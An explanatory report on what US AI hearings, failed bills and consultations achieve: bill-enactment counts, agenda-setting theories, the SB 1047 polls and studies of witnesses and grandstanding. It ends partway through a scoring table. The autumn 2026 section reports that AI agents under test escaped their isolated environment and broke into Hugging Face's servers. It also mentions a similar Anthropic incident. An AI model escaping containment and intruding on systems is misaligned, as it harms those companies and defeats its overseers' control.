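# What AI Hearings, Failed Bills and Public Consultations Achieve Without New Law

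## What can a legislature change without passing a law?

Most of what legislatures do ends without a new law. Members introduce bills that never reach a vote, committees question witnesses and publish reports, and governments ask for the public's views on plans that they may later drop. Much of this activity has concerned artificial intelligence (AI) since late 2022, when ChatGPT made the technology widely known. By June 2025 the US Congress had held numerous hearings on AI but had passed no law setting broad rules for its development or use, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own policy analysts. US states have passed more AI laws, but most of their AI bills fail too. Political scientists and lawyers have suggested several ways this work might still matter, such as drawing attention to a problem or persuading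 companies to act early.

### How the procedures work and where they stop

A bill in Congress or a US state legislature begins when a member introduces it. The chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair decides whether to schedule a hearing and a vote. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber may take it up. If it passes, the other chamber repeats the process, and the president or governor signs or vetoes the result. A bill can stop at any of these steps, usually because nobody schedules it before the session ends.

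AB 412, a 2025 California bill that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, stalled until 2026, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Another California bill that year, AB 1064, would have restricted chatbots that could harm children emotionally. It passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. A failed bill is one that did not become law in the session in which it was introduced, so the term covers vetoed bills as well as stalled ones. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from the first year, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker of state bills. In the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce their bills.

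A committee hearing is a meeting, normally public, at which legislators question invited witnesses, who also submit written testimony and read a short statement. The committee doesn't have to act on what it hears. Some hearings examine a particular bill and others explore a problem without one, and this affects who gets to speak. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* summarises a study of every US House hearing on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014. On average, committees heard from about one more environmental organisation when considering a specific bill than in exploratory hearings. In July 2011, for instance, four of the six witnesses on a set of wildlife bills came from such organisations. Two months later the same committee held an exploratory hearing on Arctic oil, and its witnesses included a labour union and a logistics company. The researchers conclude that members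 turn to specialists when they have to write legislation. They expect the same in other fields, but they studied only environmental hearings.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on the field, records 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%.

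A parliamentary inquiry is a longer investigation in which a committee of legislators takes evidence and publishes recommendations. In the United Kingdom, a select committee announces its questions, invites written submissions, hears witnesses and publishes a report, and the government customarily replies within about two months. The government may reject every recommendation, and an election can end the inquiry before the committee reports. Congress has similar bodies, and the Congressional Research Service describes one, a House task force of 24 members that finished in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 nonbinding recommendations.

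In a public consultation, a government invites comments on a plan before making a decision. Officials publish questions or a draft, set a deadline, read the replies and then adopt, amend or abandon the plan. None of this requires a statute. When the Trump administration invited ideas for a national AI Action Plan, it reportedly received more than 8,700 comments by the deadline in March 2025. The White House published the plan that July, along with three executive orders.

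### How few AI bills become law

MultiState counted 1,208 AI-related bills in the 50 states in 2025, of which 145 (12%) became law. MultiState estimates that less than 15% of all state bills become law on average, so AI bills fail at about the ordinary rate, and one bill's failure is weak evidence of how much support it had. The share also depends on what a tracker includes, and MultiState's count includes bills on study committees, budget items and self-driving cars.

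Other trackers use different criteria. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an analysis for a consumer advocacy group, used a Vanderbilt University database and found a share of 21%. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) included only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. Stanford HAI counts a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports the center's own count.

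| Tracker | State AI bills, 2025 | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | 12% |
| Winters and Weiland (to August) | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | about 9% |
| Stanford HAI | no count | 150 | – |
| Brennen | no count | 159 | – |

Few of the laws directly regulate AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) found 26 such state laws from 2025.

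The counts for 2026 are still incomplete. Brennen reports 109 state AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, against 121 in 39 states at the same point in 2025. After that count, California's governor had signed several AI bills by mid-September and had yet to act on others, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports more than 1,500 bills introduced in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine and Brennen use different definitions, so dividing enactments by introductions would give a meaningless rate. Brennen gives both figures for one topic, companion chatbots, on which legislators introduced more than 100 bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by July.

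Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is under 15%, even if "hundreds" means only 200. Nearly half of those that became law were AI provisions inside spending or defence legislation, so a bill that failed on its own may still have had its content passed as part of a larger one. No official annual enactment rate exists for 2025 or 2026. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of active bills kept by the law firm Steptoe, still had a section on restrictions for AI developers in August 2026.

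### What might change anyway

Some of the possible effects are within government. A hearing or bill may draw more public and political attention to a problem, an effect that political scientists study as agenda-setting. Lawmakers may form more accurate beliefs or learn to ask better questions. Ministers and agencies may change their plans, for example by revising a draft strategy after a consultation. A failed bill may also supply material for a later one, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did for a narrower law on advanced AI models a year later.

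Other changes reach the industry. A debate may help create a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct that people follow and criticise others for breaching, even without a legal penalty. Companies may also change what they do because they accept the norm, because customers are watching, or because they take the debate as a legislative threat, a warning that a law will follow unless they change.

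One of these effects can occur without another. A company might publish a new safety policy after a hearing in which legislators learned nothing, or a committee might learn a great deal while companies carry on as before. Evidence for one effect is therefore not evidence for another.

### Signals and deliberation

The idea of a signal helps explain how talk could have consequences. A signal is an act that reveals something about the actor's intentions or knowledge, and it is more credible when it is harder to fake. Someone viewing a flat who tells the landlord "I'm very interested" sends a weak signal, since they could say the same at ten flats in a day. Paying a non-refundable deposit is a costly signal, and a more credible one, because few people would do that without meaning to move in.

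Introducing a bill signals little commitment. States introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year and pass few of them, so a company's lawyers learn little from one more. The signal is stronger when legislators give up more to send it, for instance when a committee spends scarce time on a vote or a sponsor brings back a bill after a veto. Likewise, an executive who endorses a specific text with penalties in it shows more commitment than one who tells a committee that AI needs regulation, because the general statement risks little.

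Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, answer objections and may change their minds. A hearing can send a signal without being deliberation, as when members use their time to make speeches for the cameras. Signs of deliberation are amendments that address an objection, or a member who has changed position by the end. Privacy may help, because people find it easier to concede a point without an audience. The Senate held nine "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors before a bipartisan group of senators issued its AI roadmap in May 2024. But outsiders can't easily check whether a private discussion changed anyone's mind.

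### Why cause is hard to prove

In August 2025, US lawmakers and regulators stepped up their scrutiny of AI chatbots after a widely reported teenage suicide linked to one, according to Stanford HAI's chronology of the year. Suppose a chatbot company then held a safety review and added parental controls. The death itself, the press coverage, the fear of lawsuits and parents' worries could each have led the company to act, with or without pressure from lawmakers. The same death also prompted the lawmakers' scrutiny. Statisticians call such an event a common cause, because it leads to both the scrutiny and the company's changes, which then occur together even if neither affected the other. To credit the lawmakers, we would need to know whether the company would have acted without their scrutiny, and nobody can observe that directly.

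ChatGPT's release is a much larger common cause. The number of congressional witnesses rose sevenfold in the following year. Any company that wrote its first safety policy in 2023 did so during the hearings, but it also had new competitors, new customers and new worries among its staff.

Companies can also influence bills, as when legislators write into a bill what the leading companies already do. A company may also act because it expects a hearing, in which case the effect comes before the hearing itself. The choice of cases can mislead too, because commentators write about the few failed bills that made headlines, which are the ones most likely to have had some effect. A finding about them would not apply to the thousand or so state AI bills that fail each year, most of which probably change nothing.

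### Which evidence deserves more weight

The types of evidence below run from weakest to strongest in how well they deal with these problems, though a careful study of a weaker type can be more useful than a careless study of a stronger one.

Evidence about timing is the easiest to collect. If a company settled on a policy before anyone had proposed a hearing or a bill, the policy cannot be a response to them. Timing proves little else. Several state bills to require audits of data centres' energy or water use failed in 2025, and Brennen notes that legislators enacted several such requirements in 2026. The failed bills may have helped the later requirements pass, but growing public concern about the cost of electricity would produce the same sequence.

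Ministers and executives can reveal more about why a change happened, because they know things that outsiders can't see. But people give the reasons that suit them. A company may present a forced change as a free choice, and a legislator may claim credit for a change that was already coming. Statements are more credible when they are awkward for the speaker, such as a company's admission that it acted under pressure, and when private documents from the time support them.

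Traceable text, meaning wording or distinctive provisions that reappear in a later document, is strong evidence that the later document drew on the earlier one. Brennen traced most of the 2026 chatbot laws to two 2025 laws, from California and New York, through shared requirements such as a warning that the chatbot is not human. However, two drafts with shared text may both have copied a third. Shared text also doesn't show that the later law would have failed without the earlier one, or that any company behaves differently.

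Comparing exposed and unexposed groups helps separate a bill's effect from that of a common cause. If a scandal touched every company but only some faced a bill, the scandal is unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. The best comparisons track how much each group changed over time, assuming that both would otherwise have changed in parallel. These comparisons are fragile when the groups are small. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. If the threat worked, states with more money at stake should have legislated less. In July 2026 that seemed to be so, since states with new AI laws had an average of $742 million at stake and the rest had $921 million. But when Brennen counted California, which had not yet acted but was expected to, among the states with laws, the averages became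 $874 million and $780 million, reversing the result. The difficulty is worse for frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because nearly all of them face the same bills, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

Randomised experiments handle common causes best. Researchers randomly choose who receives a treatment, such as a briefing or a news report about a hearing, and compare them with people who did not receive it. Because the groups differ only by chance before the treatment, a later difference too large to be chance must come from the treatment. Researchers can randomise what voters read or which legislators receive a briefing, but not which AI companies face a bill. Experiments can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about attention and learning, but much less about what companies do.

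## Do hearings and bills draw public and political attention to AI?

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. DeBois wrote in *California Governor Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's supporters had still won a "moral victory" because the debate had brought AI issues into the spotlight. DeBois gave no figures for this, and the attention could also have come first, since legislators may take up a subject because people are already talking about it. Political scientists have studied agenda-setting for over fifty years, and three of their accounts give different reasons for expecting a hearing or a failed bill to matter.

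### Three accounts of how attention moves

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon concluded that three "streams" run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials decide that a condition needs fixing because of a crisis, a statistic or a run of complaints. In the policy stream, specialists such as committee staff, academics and lobbyists write proposals and argue over them, often with no law in prospect. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally a problem becomes urgent when a worked-out proposal exists and politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates have to attach their proposal to the problem while they can.

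Those advocates usually start years earlier. They give speeches, publish papers, testify at hearings and persuade members to introduce bills that nobody expects to pass, so that the idea is familiar when a window opens. Kingdon called this "softening up". If he is right, a hearing or a failed bill may not increase attention at the time. Its effect would appear later, when a crisis comes and legislators turn to a proposal they already know.

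This makes the theory hard to refute, because for years a hearing that softened people up can look the same as one that achieved nothing. The streams are also defined loosely enough to fit almost any case. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) finds them in the AI strategies of Gulf governments, which work quite differently from the US Congress. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026), a paper about Spanish song lyrics, uses them to suggest that a policy window for age ratings on music may be approaching.

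In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones counted congressional hearings and news articles over several decades on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. Policy on most of these subjects barely changed for years and then changed a great deal in a short time. They argue that because Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once, it leaves most of them to a small circle of committees, agencies and businesses that share a favourable view of the industry concerned. Critics who lose inside that circle look for another venue, such as a different committee, a court or a state government, where officials see the issue differently. If the new venue takes up the issue, the press covers the conflict, and that coverage draws in other venues.

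On this account, most hearings change nothing because the committee that usually handles the subject hears from the same people as before. A hearing matters more when it is held by a committee new to the subject, especially if the tone is critical. A failed bill may matter because its supporters then take the idea elsewhere.

Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts know about a problem but the public doesn't. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would lose by it. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. After that, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention. A hearing held during the alarm would therefore draw on attention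 that already existed, and a bill might fail just as the costs became clear. But Downs also noted that organisations founded at the peak of attention often survive its decline, and that an issue which has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than one that never has.

The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings jumped after ChatGPT's release. This looks like one of the bursts of attention that Baumgartner and Jones describe, though Congress was responding to attention AI was already getting.

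### Did Congress lead or follow in autumn 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the night of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on X. The Associated Press reported it the next day in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and by that evening the post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour.

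Much of the work on the Senate's bipartisan AI safety bill presumably came before an Anthropic insider's viral resignation post. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported less than two days after the resignation that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, and they could hardly have negotiated one from nothing in that time. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation, which it says "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had not done. The same article describes the post as having "reignited" an existing push. The senators' agreement was also short-lived, as Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*,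 reported a day after the first story that they disagreed about how far the bill should go.

Other well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, had already given similar warnings. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning spread so much further. The July break-in may be part of the answer, since it gave readers a recent example of AI agents escaping control. Years of hearings may also have made the subject more familiar, as Kingdon would suggest, but the timing cannot confirm this.

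The senators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. If the government wanted to block a model's release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

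The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had the power to move a bill, so their talks were a stronger signal than another backbencher's bill would have been. But on 14 September President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested a veto. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In Kingdon's terms, senators had an alarming problem and a proposal, but political conditions did not favour action.

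Two other senators had begun work of their own. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the July break-in. Business Standard ran a Reuters story about the letter under the headline *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). But according to the story, Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the break-in, so his letter was probably not a response to the resignation, even though he sent it the day after.

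Bernie Sanders, an independent, arranged a private briefing for senators from both parties, set for 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned for more caution about AI, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. No AI company was due to speak. Sanders explained the event partly by the enormous attention AI had received in recent weeks, so by his account the attention preceded the briefing.

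Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on AI agents on 30 September, the day after Trump announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley used the hearing to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Altman declined an invitation, which OpenAI said had arrived only the previous Friday. Most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, a position close to the president's, while Democrats asked for mandatory standards.

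The hearing came more than two months after the break-in and three weeks after Coxon's post, so it can't have created the initial alarm, but it may have kept the subject in the news for longer. It took place in a subcommittee that also handles the District of Columbia and the census, outside the Commerce Committee, where the bipartisan bill had stalled. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a change of venue, although Hawley had started the inquiry before the Commerce talks broke down. By contrast, the draft bill's limits on state enforcement would have closed venues that critics of the industry could otherwise use.

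Democrats in Congress made more proposals after the hearing. By 8 October, a House Democrat had circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had published a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The hearing might have encouraged these proposals, but so might the stalled talks, the break-in or the approaching election.

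On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can't pass laws. In Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026), its co-chair George Whitesides cites the July break-in and a similar incident at Anthropic as reasons for forming it. The caucus plans to gather developers, officials and independent experts for briefings soon after each major incident. So its members expect to keep reacting to events, but want an organisation in place before the next one. Downs thought such organisations were among the few things likely to survive a fall in public interest.

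The same sequence recurred a week later. Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared the companies' most powerful models could not be released safely, and at least four senators then called for action. In Mills's *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026), Senator Brian Schatz calls it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Sanders went further and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

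At each of these steps, legislators responded after an incident, a resignation or a news report, and several named it as their reason. They had more control over what happened next, including which committee took up the subject, whom it invited and what remedy it discussed. The evidence for softening up is weaker. Both the Senate draft and SB 1047, the failed state bill, combined safety testing with reasonable precautions against catastrophe, possibly because SB 1047 had made the idea familiar. But "reasonable" care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, so a lawyer drafting such a bill might have started there anyway.

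Downs's cycle fits the quick move from alarm to arguments about innovation and China, but three months is too short to test the rest of the cycle. The senators renewed their demands in late November, so political interest, at least, had not yet faded.

### What studies of attention have measured

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of an AI hearing or a failed AI bill on news coverage, internet searches or public opinion. A simple study could compare searches for AI in the hours before and after a hearing with searches on similar days without one. A randomised experiment could compare people who read about a hearing with people who read only about the incident behind it. Existing research addresses related questions.

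*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such studies. In one of them, Xian and colleagues found that English-language coverage of generative AI rose sharply around major technical breakthroughs and policy debates, and that articles on regulation and security clustered in those peaks. This is the closest result to a count of media coverage of legislative debate. It shows that coverage and policy debates rise together, but new AI products could be causing both. A Swedish study by Shehata and Strömbäck found that people came to see issues as more important after traditional news media covered them heavily, but not when they got little coverage. If that holds for AI, a hearing would have to generate a lot of coverage before it changed the public's priorities.

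Barberá and colleagues used social media posts to compare what US legislators and the public were discussing, and found legislators very responsive to issues the public had already raised. Bruinsma and colleagues' results suggest the same about AI in Sweden. They searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Politicians wrote none of the 11 articles about long-term risks, such as human extinction. The number of articles rose quickly from January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Bruinsma and colleagues see these results as a change for Sweden, where earlier research on computers and robotics had found that voters took their opinions from the parties. But politicians can also raise issues in speeches and parliamentary hearings, which the study did not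 examine.

A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 came closer to measuring the effect of a single event. The organisers of a talk and debate about a book on extinction from AI asked the audience the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

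A public hearing with vivid testimony might affect newcomers in a similar way. But the people surveyed had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, there was no comparison group, and the second survey came immediately after the talk. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly all of them already thought so. Most people learn about a hearing from a short news item, if at all, so the effect on the wider public is probably much smaller.

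State polls don't show a simple link between legislative activity and public alarm either. CalChamber (2025), a publication of California's main business lobby, reports that 37% of voters expected AI to affect their lives positively over the next few years and 29% expected a negative effect. A year earlier, more voters had expected a negative effect than a positive one. Between the two polls, the legislature considered more than 50 AI bills, some with strict rules for developers. The bills may still have worried some people, but the growing usefulness of AI products may have had a larger effect on average opinion.

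### What the polls on SB 1047 measured

Both sides of the fight over SB 1047 commissioned or promoted polls and cited them as evidence of what the public wanted. Support for the bill ranged from 28% to 78% in these polls, and much of that variation appears to come from differences in the questions.

The earliest poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), found 77% in favour in May 2024. The American Prospect reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for it. Interviewers described a plan to make companies test powerful AI systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed a risk of catastrophe, such as the shutdown of the power grid. They gave no argument against it. In September, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) gave voters nationwide an almost identical description and found 78% support. Another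 co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, paid for that poll and announced it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

The 80% in that title comes from a second question, which asked whether the governor should sign or reject the bill and had no "not sure" option. On that question, 20% chose rejection. When YouGov asked about the bill itself, 12% were opposed and 10% were unsure. Omitting "not sure" probably had a larger effect than these figures suggest. In July, the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, had asked Californians about signing the bill and allowed "not sure" as an answer. It found that 52% wanted the governor to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure.

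The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a rival poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), in which 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Before answering, respondents read that small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California, but they read no argument in favour. As The American Prospect pointed out, the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model. The Chamber replied that the question used language from the bill. Even so, the wording makes the poll close to useless as a measure of support for the actual bill. The co-sponsors' poll question was more accurate but left out the costs that worried opponents.

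AIPI later wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The poll described the bill's provisions and then gave arguments from both sides. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support and 25% opposition. USC's *State poll* (2024), from three California universities with no declared position on the bill, found 57% support and 15% opposition.

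| Poll (2024) | Who paid for, ran or promoted it | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Co-sponsor of the bill | Safety tests and safeguards, no objections | 77% | – |
| AIPI, July | Pro-regulation think tank | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Chamber of Commerce | Fines, bureaucracy and lost jobs, no benefits | 28% | 46% |
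| YouGov, September (national) | Co-sponsor of the bill | Safety tests and safeguards, no objections | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Pro-regulation think tank with a sceptic | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
| USC, September | Three universities | Wording not in the news release | 57% | 15% |

Support was between 57% and 62% in the university poll and the polls that gave both sides. This range is the best available estimate of how Californians responded to a description of the bill. It is less clear how firmly they held their views. In the poll AIPI wrote with Ball, 62% of respondents supported the bill when they first heard about it. When they were then asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters. When they were given the names of prominent people and organisations on each side, 48% did. The same 1,018 people answered all three questions,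 so differences between samples can't explain the decline, though the questions were not exactly the same.

AIPI's polls also come closest to tracking opinion during the fight over the bill. Support rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, when AIPI's *Poll* put opposition at 25%, and to 70% in late August. It then fell to 62% in the jointly written poll. Publicity may have caused the early rise, but the bill also changed during those weeks, and the polls had no comparison group of people who had missed the debate.

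People can support a bill without paying attention to it. Nearly half of respondents in AIPI's July poll said their representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, and AIPI acknowledged that voters gave AI less weight than other issues. The July questionnaire, YouGov's and Rosenblatt's all described the bill to respondents, but none included a question about whether they had heard of it before.

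## Do lawmakers learn from AI hearings?

A hearing could teach the legislators who attend it even if few other people notice it. Most members of Congress have no training in the subjects they vote on, and a hearing lets them question people who have. In March 2020 a Senate committee called four witnesses to explain how the new coronavirus might affect public health and the world economy. The chair said at the time that most Americans were at low risk, so he could have learned from the witnesses. *Hearings on the Hill*, a 2024 book on congressional witnesses by Ban, Park and You, uses this hearing as an example of a committee looking for information.

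Other hearings look more like theatre. In October 2021 Ralph Norman, a House Republican, had a few minutes to question the head of the federal disaster agency about Hurricane Ida. He used them to talk about crises at the border, in the economy and in Afghanistan, as Park (2023) recounts in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*. Sceptics also argue that members could learn more by reading the written testimony. Defenders reply that members cannot cross-examine a document, and that a scheduled hearing makes them and their staff prepare.

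### Who gets invited, and why

Ban and colleagues compiled records of more than 74,000 hearings and 755,000 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials made up about 25% of the witnesses, corporations 9%, and universities and think tanks together 8%. The committee's chair has the final say over who testifies, though the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing.

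*How Are Politicians Informed?*, an article by Ban, Park and You based on the same records, counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts to compare what witnesses contributed. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and private citizens and religious groups were near the bottom. The count is a rough guide to how informative a witness was, because officials used only about 32 more of these words than citizens did in an average testimony of 1,923 words, and a misleading witness can use them too.

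Ban and colleagues argue that committees look for analysis when their party interests allow it, which is more likely before the chair has committed to a bill. Officials, researchers and companies made up a higher share of the witnesses House committees invited to exploratory hearings, while unions, trade associations and membership groups made up a higher share at hearings on a specific bill. Ban and colleagues suggest that by that stage members mainly want to know who will support the bill and who will fight it. The environmental study summarised by LegBranch attributed a similar pattern to members' need for expertise. The Sierra Club has both specialist knowledge and a large membership, so inviting it doesn't show which of the two the committee wanted.

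Party control of the White House also affects who testifies. When the president and the committee majority belonged to different parties, the share of federal officials among witnesses at House hearings on legislation fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by about 2. The drop was concentrated in subjects the president had made a priority. Committee majorities seem to give up some expertise in these cases to avoid giving the president's appointees a platform.

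A committee also needs staff who can find good witnesses. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment. The office, which was still closed when ChatGPT appeared, had advised Congress on science and technology. In the two committees that had relied on it most, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24% compared with the trend in other committees. Congress also cut committee staff in 1995, which may be why the two committees could not replace the office's advice with that of outside experts.

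Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, which covers hearings from 1969 to 2021, found that academics made up a larger share of witnesses when the subject was new and a smaller share as it became familiar. Dye measured novelty by how far each hearing's summary differed from those of earlier hearings on the same topic. Dye argues that universities reward originality, so academics study problems before politicians care about them, while think tanks and agencies wait until there is demand. Stanford HAI recorded a fall in academia's share of witnesses at AI hearings, which fits this account, but industry's share grew most clearly.

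### How much of a hearing is performance?

Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* scored about a million statements that House members made in 12,820 hearings between 1997 and 2016. It defines grandstanding as praising or denouncing a person or institution, taking a position on subjective grounds, or asking questions meant to embarrass a witness. 169 trained online workers compared 3,000 sample paragraphs in pairs, choosing the one that sounded more like grandstanding, and a statistical model turned their 30,000 choices into scores. Park then trained machine-learning models on most of these paragraphs and used them to score everything else from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs held back for testing, the predicted scores correlated with the workers' scores at 0.70, which is good but leaves plenty of room for error on any single statement.

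The same member grandstanded more when in the minority than when in the majority, by 0.6 points when the president and the House majority were from different parties and by 1.3 points when they were from the same party. For comparison, a member's average grandstanding score typically varied by 4.3 points from one two-year Congress to another. Chairs scored about 4 points lower than other members. Members of committees on foreign affairs and national security, areas where the president has most of the power, scored higher. Park concludes that members make speeches when they have little chance of making policy.

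These scores show which statements contain more grandstanding than others, but Park is explicit that they can't show how common it is overall. The complaint that hearings are mostly theatre therefore has no figure to support it. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) tested whether a computer could tell a member's party from the wording of a question. Across 16,130 hearings, it was right 59% of the time, 8 percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. In some committees it did little better than chance, and in others it was right more than 70% of the time. Hearings evidently differ a great deal, though a question that sounds the same from either party may still be a performance.

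Members have a reason to grandstand. Park's 2023 study found that when a member's grandstanding score rose by 10 points, the member's vote share at the next election was about 0.7 percentage points higher. Effectiveness at passing bills had no detectable relationship with votes. Political action committees, which raise and distribute campaign money, gave more to effective lawmakers but did not respond to grandstanding. Park calls these results correlational, since something else that changed over a member's career could explain both the speeches and the votes. The reward may not extend to personal insults. Dolan (2026), in *Republican lawmakers lead the trend of using insults to chase media attention*, describes a study in which politicians who often used insults got far more coverage but did no better at elections.

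Exploratory hearings, held early in Congress's work on a subject, attract more researchers but may also bring more grandstanding. *Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at those about solutions or how to carry them out. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties also grandstand more when questioning researchers, especially those from think tanks and on subjects that divide the parties. AI did not divide the parties neatly in 2023, which may have reduced grandstanding, but Park's grandstanding scores stop in 2016, too early to test this.

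### Scoring one exchange

A member who isn't grandstanding may still deliberate badly, for example by ignoring a good objection. The most widely used measure of deliberation is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that the better argument should settle a disagreement. Coders use seven items to score each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done.

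At the Senate's first "Oversight of AI" hearing, on 16 May 2023, for example, Senator Lindsey Graham asked three witnesses whether the simplest and most effective answer was a new agency, nimbler and smarter than Congress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, agreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to build on existing regulators. Graham cut in to say that no agency regulated the technology. Montgomery said she did not think a new one was needed and began to explain, but Graham interrupted again and said IBM was against an agency. The scores below are the author's own, and another coder could reasonably score several items a point higher or lower.

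| Item | Scale | Graham | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
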